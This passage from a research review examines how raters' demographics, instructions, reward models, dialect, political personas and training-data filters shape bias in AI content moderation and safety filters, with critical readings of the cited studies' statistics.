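In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) tested crowd workers for party bias. They told the workers that they were moderating a real website that banned political content. The posts came from accounts that Twitter had linked to a Russian disinformation campaign, and workers decided whether each one was political, not whether it was harmful. Workers correctly classified 83–84% of posts from accounts aimed at conservatives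 but only 69–73% of posts from accounts aimed at liberals. The workers' own party had no significant effect on accuracy, so the gap may have come from the posts, some of which were probably harder to classify.

The study also reports that politically mixed teams had more than twice the odds of a correct decision, but this result should be treated with caution. Teams labelled a post political if even one worker voted that it was. On the same posts, that rule should catch at least as many political posts as a worker acting alone, yet the reported true positive rate fell from about 68% to about 38%. The sample size is also unclear, because the researchers report hiring 627 workers and excluding 190 who withheld consent, which leaves 437, but they analysed 468.

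*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) also reports generally small links between raters' demographics and their labels for US election posts. The strongest was between political ideology and the label "speculation", at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Safety ratings of AI outputs

Hate speech studies collect ratings of people's posts, but AI companies mostly need ratings of their models' outputs. In the DICES datasets, raters who reported their demographics judged the safety of chatbot conversations. One of the datasets, DICES-350, has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke unsafe replies.

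A 2025 analysis of 36,400 of its ratings from 104 raters used a Rasch model, which estimates how strict each rater is separately from how harmful each conversation is. Asian raters judged 39.1% of conversations unsafe, white raters 28.7%, and all other raters 33.9%. Age and gender had no significant effect, and the racial gaps varied by topic.

There were only 21 Asian and 25 white raters, so a few unusually strict people could account for much of the gap. The analysis also compared raters with one another, not with a correct answer, so it can't show whether Asian raters noticed real harms or white raters avoided false alarms.

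The same analysis simulated teams of different sizes by drawing raters from the dataset. Average reliability, meaning agreement between raters, rose from 62.2% in teams of three to 70.3% in teams of ten. More diverse teams were also more reliable, but they tended to be larger, so the simulation doesn't separate the benefit of diversity from that of team size.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that demographics were only weakly related to ratings in DICES, but strongly related to ratings in a large toxicity dataset. The weak relationship in DICES is compatible with the Rasch result, because two groups can differ by ten points on average while their members' ratings overlap so much that a rater's race hardly helps predict a label.

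*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) shows how a Rasch model can correct scores for raters' strictness. This is useful if strictness is just a habit. But if one group is stricter because it recognises harms that others miss, the correction would discard the information the company hired those raters to provide.

### Group membership or individual values

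Researchers disagree about whether demographic groups or individual values better predict a rater's labels. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, cite earlier findings that moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than demographics do. They argue that demographic groups can still be a useful substitute because measuring values is expensive.

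Their own analysis helps to show how good a substitute. They searched 1,062 publications and found only eight datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. For each dataset they fitted a model in which rater *i*'s rating of item *j* is

H = β + u + v + ε

Here β is the overall average, u is the rater's strictness, v is the item's harmfulness and ε is what remains. The researchers then added age, gender and ethnicity, where available, and measured how far the unexplained variance in u fell. If demographics fully explained why some raters are stricter than others, that variance would fall by 100%. They repeated this with the rater's cultural zone, a group of countries whose people give similar answers in surveys about values.

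The table gives three of the datasets. DIVE covers generated images, and in PRISM people rated their own conversations with chatbots.

| Dataset | Raters | Raters per item | Variance explained by demographics | Variance explained by cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 119 | 52 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| DIVE | 636 | 32 | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| PRISM | about 1,300 | 1 | 2.7% | 1.4% |

Across all eight datasets, demographics explained an average of 5.3% of the variance in strictness, and cultural zone explained 5.1%. The average for cultural zone falls to 3.2% without CulturalFrames, where it explained 18.4%. Raters from each culture judged different items in that dataset, so the items could account for some of the difference. Adding cultural zone to demographics improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, so culture appears to have a real but small effect. About 95% of the variation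 in strictness is between people in the same group, which supports explanations based on individual values and habits.

Two groups can be equally strict on average while objecting to different items. Saakyan and colleagues therefore divided countries into four groups by their values and looked for items that only one group would probably consider unsafe. About 10% of items qualified in most of the datasets. One was a post attacking the Catholic Church, which all five raters from one group but none of the eight from another judged harmful.

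That 10% probably includes some chance results, because the method accepts groups of only three raters. Even if 40% of people in every culture considered an item unsafe, the method would flag it about 21% of the time when comparing two groups of three raters. Most items had more raters than this, but when the researchers required a probability of 70% instead of 50%, the share of flagged items fell to about 3%.

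Recruiting raters from many groups is worthwhile for a company because it can reveal items that a uniform pool would miss, but each item needs several raters from each group, since one person can't represent a group. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) also warns against inferring an individual's judgements from group averages. Asking raters about relevant beliefs would also be sensible and can be quick, since the second part of the 2021 study by Sap and colleagues replaced each full attitude scale with a single question. Few dataset makers do anything similar. More than half of the hate speech datasets surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) don't report raters' demographics, and only three report their political leanings.

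AI models are not yet an easy solution to this problem. Saakyan and colleagues had four language models predict each cultural group's judgement. On the one dataset with ratings from all four groups, the models did not consistently beat a rule that always answered "unsafe". All four models were fairly small, so the strongest current ones might do better.

### Instructions and task layout

A company can change its instructions much more easily than its raters' beliefs, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the ratings a lot. In the first group of the 2019 experiment, raters marked tweets in African American English as offensive to themselves in 26.9% of ratings, and as potentially offensive to anyone in 42.5%. A company that asks the second question will therefore get a stricter filter from the same raters.

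The question that a study's designers choose can also change the gaps it finds between groups of raters. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, had 637 people rate 1,000 generated images on a scale from 0 to 4. Black raters' average was 0.39 points higher than white raters' when the question was how harmful they themselves found an image, but only 0.19 points higher when it was how harmful others would find it. The gap between women and men fell from 0.21 to 0.08.

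Raters also judged things they weren't supposed to. Wang and colleagues analysed 5,372 comments and found that some raters assessed the text prompt despite instructions to concentrate on the image, and that others treated a distorted face as a sign of harm. Raters could therefore judge a weaker model's images to be less safe because they are badly drawn. The researchers conclude that guidelines shape raters' judgements of harm, but every rater received the same instructions, so the study can't measure that effect.

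Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, developed a way to find such problems without asking raters to explain their ratings. They break each conversation into simple features, such as "user asks for advice" or "model changes the subject", and fit a small set of rules that predicts when a particular rater will answer "unsafe". Comparing those rules with rules fitted to experts' labels shows where the rater differs from the experts.

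Some DICES-350 raters misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't clearly cover either case. Raters' standards also differed between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, but older raters were more likely to accept it.

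Clearer instructions should help raters who misread the task, but if raters disagree about whether politely ignoring a falsehood is harmful, the company has to decide whose view to adopt. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, may prevent some of the confusion by having raters judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately and consult written standards in borderline cases. The description of its method doesn't include a comparison with a simpler form, so this benefit is a reasonable guess.

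A detailed policy doesn't necessarily remove disparities. In the moderation experiment by Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, some workers were asked only "Is this political?", while others applied Twitter's official policy. The policy did not significantly change overall accuracy. On posts aimed at liberals, accuracy was 73% with the policy and 69% without it, but the evidence that this difference was more than chance was weak.

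The organisation also decides how to combine the ratings. Suppose one pool of raters has a 28.7% chance of calling a conversation unsafe and another has a 39.1% chance, as in the Rasch analysis, and three raters from the same pool judge each conversation independently. If one vote is enough, the first pool marks 64% of conversations as unsafe and the second marks 77%. Under majority vote the figures are 20% and 34%, and if all three raters must agree they are 2% and 6%. These numbers are only illustrative because real conversations differ in how harmful they are, but they show that the voting rule can matter more than which pool the raters come from.

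Majority vote is a common way to combine raters' labels, and 48 of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* use it. Nine others discard items on which raters disagree, so a classifier trained on them has fewer hard cases to learn from. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups judged unsafe some conversations that the majority passed. They suggest adding those groups' rules to the majority's. Since the added rules can only make a conversation count as unsafe, this would reduce under-blocking but increase over-blocking.

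### Reward models

When a company trains a reward model, raters' disagreements become differences in score. In the usual method, the probability that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 depends on the two scores, r₁ and r₂:

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If 70% of raters prefer the first of two answers, training pushes its score about 0.85 above the second's. The size of that gap still reflects the 30% who disagreed. But a main model trained to get the highest score will learn to give the first answer nearly every time, so the minority's preference can have almost no effect on what users see.

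Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whose opinions seven open reward models favour. She gave the models 493 questions from US opinion surveys, converted their scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but ranking the groups by how well each model matched them gave similar results, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views worst. Elle found no evidence that prompting could steer the models away from these biases.

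The measure itself might explain part of this pattern. A reward model that gives "yes" and "no" the same score comes out at 50–50, which is closer to a group that splits 55–45 than to one that splits 90–10, even if the model leans towards neither group. People with extreme political views probably give more lopsided answers, so models with weak preferences would match them badly. The shared ranking is therefore not clear evidence that the raters behind these models came from the favoured groups.

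Companies often choose reward models by their benchmark scores, but a model with a better score isn't necessarily less biased. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) had reward models choose between a stereotypical sentence and one that reversed the stereotype. One leading model, Skywork-8B, chose the reversed sentence in 49% of pairs, which looks neutral only because opposite biases on different topics cancelled out in the average. Converted from log-odds, its rate of choosing the reversed sentence was about 36% for gender, 42% for occupations, 57% for race and 60% for religion.

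Across 24 reward models, scores on the standard benchmark, RewardBench, correlated at 0.80 with accuracy on questions about safety, ethics and moral norms, at 0.56 with avoiding stereotypes about race, and at 0.52 with avoiding stereotypes about religion. For gender stereotypes the correlation was −0.37, which was not statistically significant, so a company could not rely on the top-ranked model to avoid them. The positive correlations may be due more to the underlying language models than to benchmark quality, because the relationship vanished within families of related models.

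A second test of gender bias used sentences that differed only in their pronouns. Skywork-8B scored the male versions higher, while two other leading models scored the female ones higher. The models were trained on partly overlapping preference data, so if raters' prejudice were the main source of the bias, one would expect them to lean the same way. In the stereotype test, however, 12 of 16 dedicated reward models significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the reverse. That shared tendency could come from raters or equally from the text used to train the underlying language models.

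Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't use the reward models to train anything, so we don't know whether a preference for stereotypical sentences would affect whose requests a finished chatbot refuses.

### The missing link to deployed filters

Studies of raters and reward models rarely include a filter that a company uses. The 2021 study by Sap and colleagues is an exception, since it compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with racism ratings from the study's own raters. The scores correlated at 0.29 with ratings by people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings by people low in them. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the researchers describe this part of the study as a pilot. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that Perspective had learned from raters with racist beliefs, because a filter that relied mainly on swear words might also miss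 politely worded racism.

The raters in that study also gave their own opinions, whereas companies generally want raters to apply a written policy. Sap and colleagues accept that detailed definitions could make labels vary less, but point out that dialect bias had appeared in datasets whose raters had such definitions, including the two from the 2019 study. Policies may therefore reduce the influence of raters' beliefs without eliminating it, but nobody can tell how much a given company's policy reduces it without seeing the company's labels.

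Some companies now rely less on human raters. Reflection AI, for example, used an AI judge for Beam's safety training. But AI judges don't necessarily label consistently. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label answers about drugs and weapons, each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of them. To trace a bias through such a system, an investigator would need to know which model was the judge, what instructions it had, and who rated its training data.

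## Experiments that change a filter's training data or instructions

Two finished filters usually differ in their training text, labels, design and threshold, so comparing them doesn't reveal which difference matters. Researchers can find out by changing only one input. Repeating the training from different random starting points shows how much the results vary by chance, and any larger difference must come from the changed input. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) looked for dialect bias at each stage of building a language model, but its experiments were mainly observational, with no controlled changes to training, so they can't establish the cause.

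### Partisan training text

To study political slant, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further trained copies of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning ones. They first removed text that a hate speech classifier had flagged, to avoid creating hateful models. They then trained each copy to detect hate speech, using the same labelled posts and settings, and to detect misinformation, using the same labelled claims.

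The four hate speech detectors were about equally accurate overall. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful posts and on other posts, ranged from 88.3% to 88.8%, and unaltered RoBERTa scored 88.7%. Their scores differed more when broken down by the group targeted. On hate speech against Black people, the left-leaning versions scored 89.9% and 89.8%, and the right-leaning versions scored 88.8% and 88.0%. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning versions scored higher, at 86.4% and 86.9%, compared with 86.2% and 85.1% for the left-leaning versions.

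Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning models at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people. The result for men doesn't really fit this conclusion. The model trained on right-leaning news scored highest for men (86.9%), but the one trained on right-leaning Reddit forums scored lowest (83.7%), and the two averaged slightly less than the left-leaning pair. The scores for individual groups have no margins of error, and some of the differences are only about a point.

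Misinformation detection showed a clearer partisan pattern. Left-leaning and right-leaning versions were stricter with false claims from outlets on the opposing side and missed more from outlets on their own. For example, both right-leaning versions accepted a claim from Donald Trump about record crime, and both left-leaning versions accepted a claim from Bernie Sanders about water prices. The dataset labels both claims false.

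The experiment shows that the text a model is trained on before it sees any moderation labels can change which mistakes it later makes. Political opinions may not have caused the change, because left-leaning and right-leaning forums also differ in topics, slang and quality of writing. The training text was also far more slanted than a company's would normally be. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found between 1.6 and 6.2 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the collections it examined.

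Feng and colleagues also combined the partisan models' decisions, which raised balanced accuracy on hate speech to 90.2%. They suggest that the variety of perspectives helped, but averaging several models often improves accuracy anyway. The researchers compared the combination only with single models, not with a group of models that shared the same politics.

### The same prompts in five dialects

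Kim and colleagues ran two kinds of controlled experiment on filters for image generators. They first changed only the dialect of a prompt and recorded whether a trained filter's decision changed. Then they retrained a filter on different mixtures of dialects.

The study used 4,616 prompts in standard American English. Of these, 2,216 were harmful prompts from an existing benchmark, and 2,400 were harmless photo captions that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had expanded into detailed prompts. GPT-5.4 then rewrote every prompt in African American, Chicano, colloquial Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English, which added 23,080 prompts. The study excluded any prompt that GPT-5.4 refused to rewrite in one or more of the dialects, so the most graphic categories are smaller than planned.

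The prompts went through three text filters. NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier, LatentGuard is a research filter that measures how close a prompt is to a list of harmful concepts, and the third is OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that NSFW-T and LatentGuard wrongly flagged and the percentage of harmful prompts that each filter caught. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged no more than 0.25% of harmless prompts in any variety.

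| Variety of English | NSFW-T, harmless flagged | NSFW-T, harmful caught | LatentGuard, harmless flagged | LatentGuard, harmful caught | OpenAI, harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 71.6 | 3.8 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
| African American | 32.4 | 88.1 | 8.1 | 52.4 | 26.9 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 76.1 | 2.8 | 45.2 | 28.2 |
| Singaporean | 21.3 | 74.1 | 8.6 | 41.9 | 28.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 69.4 | 1.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
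| Jamaican | 8.0 | 73.2 | 6.5 | 41.7 | 25.4 |

Kim and colleagues call these differences a "dialect penalty", but the effect varied by dialect. In African American English, NSFW-T's true positive and false positive rates were both about 16 points higher than in standard English. It separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well, but behaved as if its threshold were lower. In Chicano English, the false positive rate rose by 28 points and the true positive rate by less than 5, so the filter became worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Jamaican English, it produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than in standard English.

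The paper also says that LatentGuard "over-flags" harmful prompts in dialect. Flagging a harmful prompt is correct, so LatentGuard's false positive rate is better evidence of over-blocking. That rate roughly doubled in African American and Singaporean English and fell in Chicano and Indian English. OpenAI's service missed somewhat more harmful prompts in most of the dialects. It also caught fewer in Bavarian than in standard German (24.1% against 31.9%) and slightly fewer in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic. One filter could therefore over-block dialect speakers while another protects them less.

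Kim and colleagues also tested whether the image generator contributed to the disparity. Without any safeguards, changing the prompt's dialect shifted the images' average toxicity scores by less than two points on a 100-point scale. They then added PromptGuard, which attaches a learned safety instruction to the model's internal representation of the prompt. With PromptGuard, images matched the request noticeably less well for 20% of harmless prompts in standard English and 40–50% in the dialects. With a different safeguard, which steers the image during generation, this happened for under 1% of harmless prompts in standard English and in every dialect. A worse match can reflect poor image quality as well as censorship, but the contrast suggests that the disparity arises mostly when software processes the text.

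### Was it the dialect?

A filter might react to any unusual text, whether or not it is in dialect. To test this, the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts. They adjusted the number of typos until each misspelt prompt was as far from the original as the dialect version was, measured in the internal representation of CLIP, a model that relates text to images. They repeated this with five sets of typos.

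The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point, so its errors in Chicano and African American English are not a general reaction to odd text. The control supports the paper's argument less well for the other two filters. Typos alone raised LatentGuard's false positive rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, which accounts for most of its increase in African American and Singaporean English. They also account for more than half of the drop in OpenAI's true positive rate in Jamaican English.

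However, the rewriting often made sentences more casual, which typos don't do. One harmless prompt describes a train at a platform with its "interior lights glowing". In the Chicano version, the lights are "all glowing and stuff", and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.15 to 0.93. Misspelt versions of the same prompt stayed below 0.2. According to what appears to be its model card, michellejieli's *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification*, the filter was trained on 14,317 Reddit posts to catch "inappropriate and unprofessional" text. Such a filter could well give higher scores to a chatty tone in any dialect. A casual standard-English version of each prompt would have been a useful extra control.

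The researchers checked the machine translations by having a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the dialect prompts back into standard English. Three automated scorers then compared the results with the originals. OpenAI's moderation service made the same decision on both texts in 98.9% of pairs, an AI judge gave both the same harm rating on a five-point scale in 94.9%, and a third model found the same content in 98.5%. This is good evidence that the rewriting preserved what the prompts asked for. But both texts in each pair are in standard English, so if GPT-5.4 added a casual tone and Gemini removed it, the comparison would not detect the change. The content scores were also lowest for harmless prompts in Chicano English (93.2%), where NSFW-T's errors rose most.

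Evidence is mixed on whether machine-written dialect resembles real speech. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans judged model-written African American English to be as authentic as transcribed interviews, and not mocking. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to fill such text with stereotypes about Black people's upbringings, though in a very positive tone. Kim and colleagues took their rewriting method from *EnDive* (2025), which had native speakers rate its translations, but they used it on another kind of text and had no native speakers check the result. They say that their prompts don't represent any community.

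De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, point out that most evaluations of this kind use synthetic or decontextualised text, and they tested models on recorded conversations instead. However, ordinary conversations rarely contain the same statement in two dialects, which a controlled comparison needs. Machine translation can produce these matched pairs, but the error rates measured on them aren't necessarily those that real speakers face.

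### Retraining with more dialect

To test whether a shortage of dialect in the training data could cause such errors, Kim and colleagues retrained DistilBERT, the kind of small language model NSFW-T is built on. They kept the training set at about 4,150 prompts and changed only the share in standard English. They never split the six versions of a prompt between the training and test sets, so the model couldn't pass the test by recognising a translation of a prompt it had trained on. They trained each set-up ten times from different random starting points.

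The table shows the average gap in false positive rates between the dialects and standard English, in percentage points. The last two columns give the results for two remedies for unbalanced data.

| Standard English in training data | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.47 | – | – |
| 99.5% | 5.24 | 3.00 | 2.93 |
| 99% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 97.5% | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
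| One-sixth (all varieties equal) | 0.00 | – | – |

Making dialect prompts 1% of the training data nearly eliminated the gap. That is only about 42 prompts, or roughly four harmful and four harmless ones per dialect. Because nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that the composition of the training data can create a disparity.

Balanced sampling leaves the unbalanced collection as it is but changes how often the model trains on each part. DistilBERT trained on batches of 16 prompts. When 0.5% of the collection is in dialect, a random batch has about an 8% chance of containing any dialect prompts, so mistakes on dialect hardly affect what the model learns. Balanced sampling draws equally from 12 groups, one of harmful and one of harmless prompts for each of the six varieties. On average, 13 of the 16 prompts are then in dialect, but the model trains on the same few dialect prompts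 repeatedly.

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, uses the same balanced batches and also gives more weight to whichever groups the model currently handles worst. After each batch, the weight q of group g changes to

q × exp(0.01 × ℓ)

where ℓ is the group's average loss, a measure of its error, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to one. Comparing GroupDRO only with ordinary training would mix up the effects of the batches and the weights. Balanced sampling on its own separates them. At 99.5% standard English it reduced the gap by 2.24 points, and adding the weights reduced it by only another 0.07. The batches therefore account for about 97% of the improvement, probably because the model soon made few errors on any group's training prompts and the weights had little left to correct.

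The results varied a lot between runs, however. At 99.5%, the gap under ordinary training had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across the ten runs, which is larger than the average gap. Under balanced sampling, the standard deviation was 5.6 points. The researchers note that the extra gain from GroupDRO is well within this variation, but so is the gain from balanced sampling. Balanced sampling is an easy and sensible remedy, but ten runs aren't enough to show that it works reliably when data is this scarce. Adding even a few dozen more dialect prompts narrowed the gap far more.

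The test was also very easy. Models trained on 1% dialect or more got nearly every prompt right, which real moderation filters don't. One possible reason is that the harmless prompts are mostly lists of photographic keywords, while the harmful examples in the paper read like ordinary sentences. A model trained only on standard English could have learned to treat sentences as harmful. Rewriting a keyword list in dialect sometimes made it more like a sentence, and the model would have flagged it for that reason. Training on a few rewritten harmless prompts would quickly correct this mistake.

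Kim and colleagues describe the dialect penalty as a "direct consequence" of unbalanced training data. That is right for the model they retrained, but it explains the finished filters less well. The retrained models had almost no gap in true positive rates, so they don't reproduce the errors of OpenAI's service. A shortage of dialect in the training data also doesn't obviously explain why NSFW-T did better in Jamaican English than in standard English. Its labels, which reflect someone's judgement of what language is unprofessional, could matter as much as its mix of dialects.

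Balanced sampling also requires knowing which dialect each training example is in and which group has too few examples. It isn't always obvious which group that is. In the training data for an Arabic filter described in *AK_QMUL at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026), the smallest group was harmless prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, at 7.6%, so the developers added more standard Arabic examples. They also trained the filter to distinguish safe and unsafe text separately for standard and dialectal Arabic. Like collecting more posts from a group, balanced sampling won't help much if the labels are biased.

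### Moderators with political personas

Companies increasingly moderate content with general-purpose language models that follow written instructions, and changing an instruction is much easier than retraining a model. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a political identity in the instructions would change a model's decisions. It used six open models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, and three that also accept images as input.

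Each model took the Political Compass Test while playing each of 200,000 computer-generated characters. The test has 62 statements and scores the answers on two scales, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. The researchers then picked 400 characters with extreme scores for each model. Each model played its 400 characters while classifying 10,000 posts from the hate speech collection that Feng and colleagues had used, 458 memes, and 688 abusive Reddit posts about political groups.

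Accuracy on the hate speech posts barely changed. For the Qwen text model, it was 80.8% without a persona and 81.3% with one. But the personas did shift the threshold for labelling a post as hate speech. The larger Llama model labelled 31.5% of posts as hate speech when playing authoritarian right-wing characters and 36.7% when playing libertarian left-wing ones. Its true positive rate rose from 73.8% to 83.5%, and the published figures imply that its false positive rate rose from about 20% to 24%. A company that monitored only accuracy would miss this shift, because the extra correct flags and the extra false positives nearly cancelled out.

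On posts about politics, the larger models also favoured the political side of the characters they were playing. The table gives the percentage of abusive posts that each text model flagged when playing economically left-wing or right-wing characters.

| Target of the abuse | Llama 8B, left | Llama 8B, right | Qwen 32B, left | Qwen 32B, right | Llama 70B, left | Llama 70B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
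| Left-wingers | 60.5 | 42.0 | 48.4 | 35.1 | 61.2 | 41.4 |
| Democrats | 54.8 | 41.5 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 64.9 | 49.0 |
| Right-wingers | 56.6 | 42.5 | 44.1 | 50.4 | 63.1 | 75.9 |
| Republicans | 51.2 | 40.6 | 45.1 | 51.4 | 55.5 | 68.0 |

The smallest model was stricter when playing a left-wing character, whoever the target was. In the two larger models, left-wing and right-wing characters each flagged more abuse aimed at their own side. Characters from the same corner of the political compass also agreed more with each other than with the rest, and this difference was bigger in the larger Llama model. Civelli and colleagues suggest that in-group protection grows with model size. That is plausible, but the cleanest evidence is a single comparison between two sizes of one model family.

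Every post in the political set was abusive, so the experiment measures only under-blocking. A right-wing character that flagged 75.9% of abuse against right-wingers might have been good at recognising it, or might have flagged almost any criticism of them. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing it on acceptable posts that criticise the same groups.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found smaller effects on general hate speech. It tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on 13,320 posts from the same collection, varying the wording of both the persona and the task. The assigned ideology had a statistically significant effect on how likely the models were to call a post hateful, but the effect was no larger than those of other parts of the prompt. The target of the hate mattered more. With no persona,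 the models ranked a hateful post above an acceptable one 69% of the time on average when the target was LGBTQ+ people, and 57% of the time when it was women. Guessing would score 50%. The follow-up didn't repeat the test on abuse of political groups, so it doesn't contradict the finding about in-group protection.

Debevc and colleagues also criticise the Political Compass Test. Its statements date from 2001, and random answers to it look like centrism. Civelli and colleagues largely avoided the problem with random answers by choosing characters with extreme scores.

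Politically meaningless changes to the instructions can have larger effects than a persona. *Safety-Flag* (2026) swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt. On one benchmark, this cut the false positive rate of the small Llama model that Civelli and colleagues also used from 97% to 33%. On another, a Gemma model went from mostly over-blocking to mostly under-blocking. A difference of a few points between personas is therefore hard to interpret unless it persists across many wordings. In-group protection is less likely to be an accident of wording, because the direction of the difference depended on the target in a politically meaningful way.

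### From small open models to commercial filters

The retraining experiment shows that too little dialect in the training data can cause over-blocking, but the gap in a commercial filter could be much larger or smaller. If anything, the result makes it less likely that a shortage of dialect alone explains disparities in large commercial filters. About 1% dialect in the training data was enough to nearly close the gap, and a company that trains on millions of real messages may well have that much, although real moderation is harder than the test and would probably need more examples. If a filter was trained on plenty of a dialect and still over-blocks it, the labels are a likelier cause, as they were in the 2019 study of tweets by Sap and colleagues.

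OpenAI's moderation service was the only commercial filter in the dialect study, and outsiders can't retrain it. Kim and colleagues also couldn't test the safeguards built into commercial image generators such as Midjourney. Their NSFW-T results are therefore poor evidence of what users of those products experience, especially since OpenAI's service almost never flagged the harmless prompts.

Assigned personas are further from commercial practice, and none of these experiments includes a case of a company telling its moderation model to act as a partisan. Civelli and colleagues chose extreme characters to make any effect easy to see. They tested only open models and acknowledge that models with more extensive safety training might respond differently. The persona experiment shows that a political identity in the instructions can change a filter's decisions, but it does not show that commercial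 filters have such an identity.

Companies write policies rather than personas, and models don't always respond as strongly to a policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that image filters often recognised risky content but didn't reliably follow a changed policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), making the policy more detailed left about 95% of two open models' decisions unchanged, though the posts were randomly selected and many were probably easy cases. A political slant in a company's policy might therefore have less effect than a persona would. Researchers could test this by giving one model several policies written by teams with different politics and comparing its errors on the same posts, including acceptable criticism of each side.

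## Studies of what filters removed from training data

How much dialect a model is trained on depends partly on what its developer removed from the data. Most large language models are trained on web pages, and many use a public archive of them called Common Crawl. Developers clean this text before training. Researchers who can get both the filtered and unfiltered copies of a collection can compare them to see how much text was removed and whose it was.

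### How developers clean web text

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a typical filtering sequence. The developers first filtered pages by web address, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words. They then discarded about half of the documents for not being in English and 24% of the rest for low quality. They also removed duplicates.

Many of the criteria were created for other purposes. C4, a collection built from Common Crawl in 2019, leaves out every page that contains a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues explain in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that the list was first made to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) filters adult content with a blocklist usually used to control internet access in schools.

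Toxicity classifiers mostly learn from online comments that raters labelled for moderation. Perspective, for example, estimates whether a comment is rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Quality classifiers learn to recognise text that resembles chosen reference texts. For GPT-3, OpenAI's reference texts were Wikipedia, books, and web pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts.

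Each judgement may have been sensible in its original setting. A search engine does little harm by not suggesting the word "sex", because users can still type it. But a training data filter that deletes every page containing the word also deletes pages about sex education.

### The C4 word list

The word list cut C4 by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million. But the text shrank by 21%, from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, probably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 excluded documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics.

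The researchers used a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to estimate which variety of English each document was in. The list removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as white-aligned English. Among 22 kinds of identity mention, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in excluded documents. The researchers read a sample of 50 excluded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual, so most of the sample was material the list was meant to remove.

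The dialect figures show how much text was removed, not how much was removed wrongly, and they depend on an unreliable classifier. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied the same classifier to 12 collections and had three native speakers of AAE check 1,054 of the C4 texts. Even where the classifier was at least 90% confident, the raters found features of AAE in only 23% of texts. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so some of the 42% removed was probably junk. But every AAE feature measured with a separate grammar-detection tool became rarer after the word list was applied, so the list did affect the dialect itself.

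Deas and colleagues counted about 281,000 AAE documents in C4 with the list and 447,000 without it, but even the larger number is only 0.11% of the collection. Most of the shortage must therefore come from other filters or from the web pages that Common Crawl collects. In the other collections, AAE's share ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, to 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. They also tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most were more likely to keep white-aligned English than AAE.

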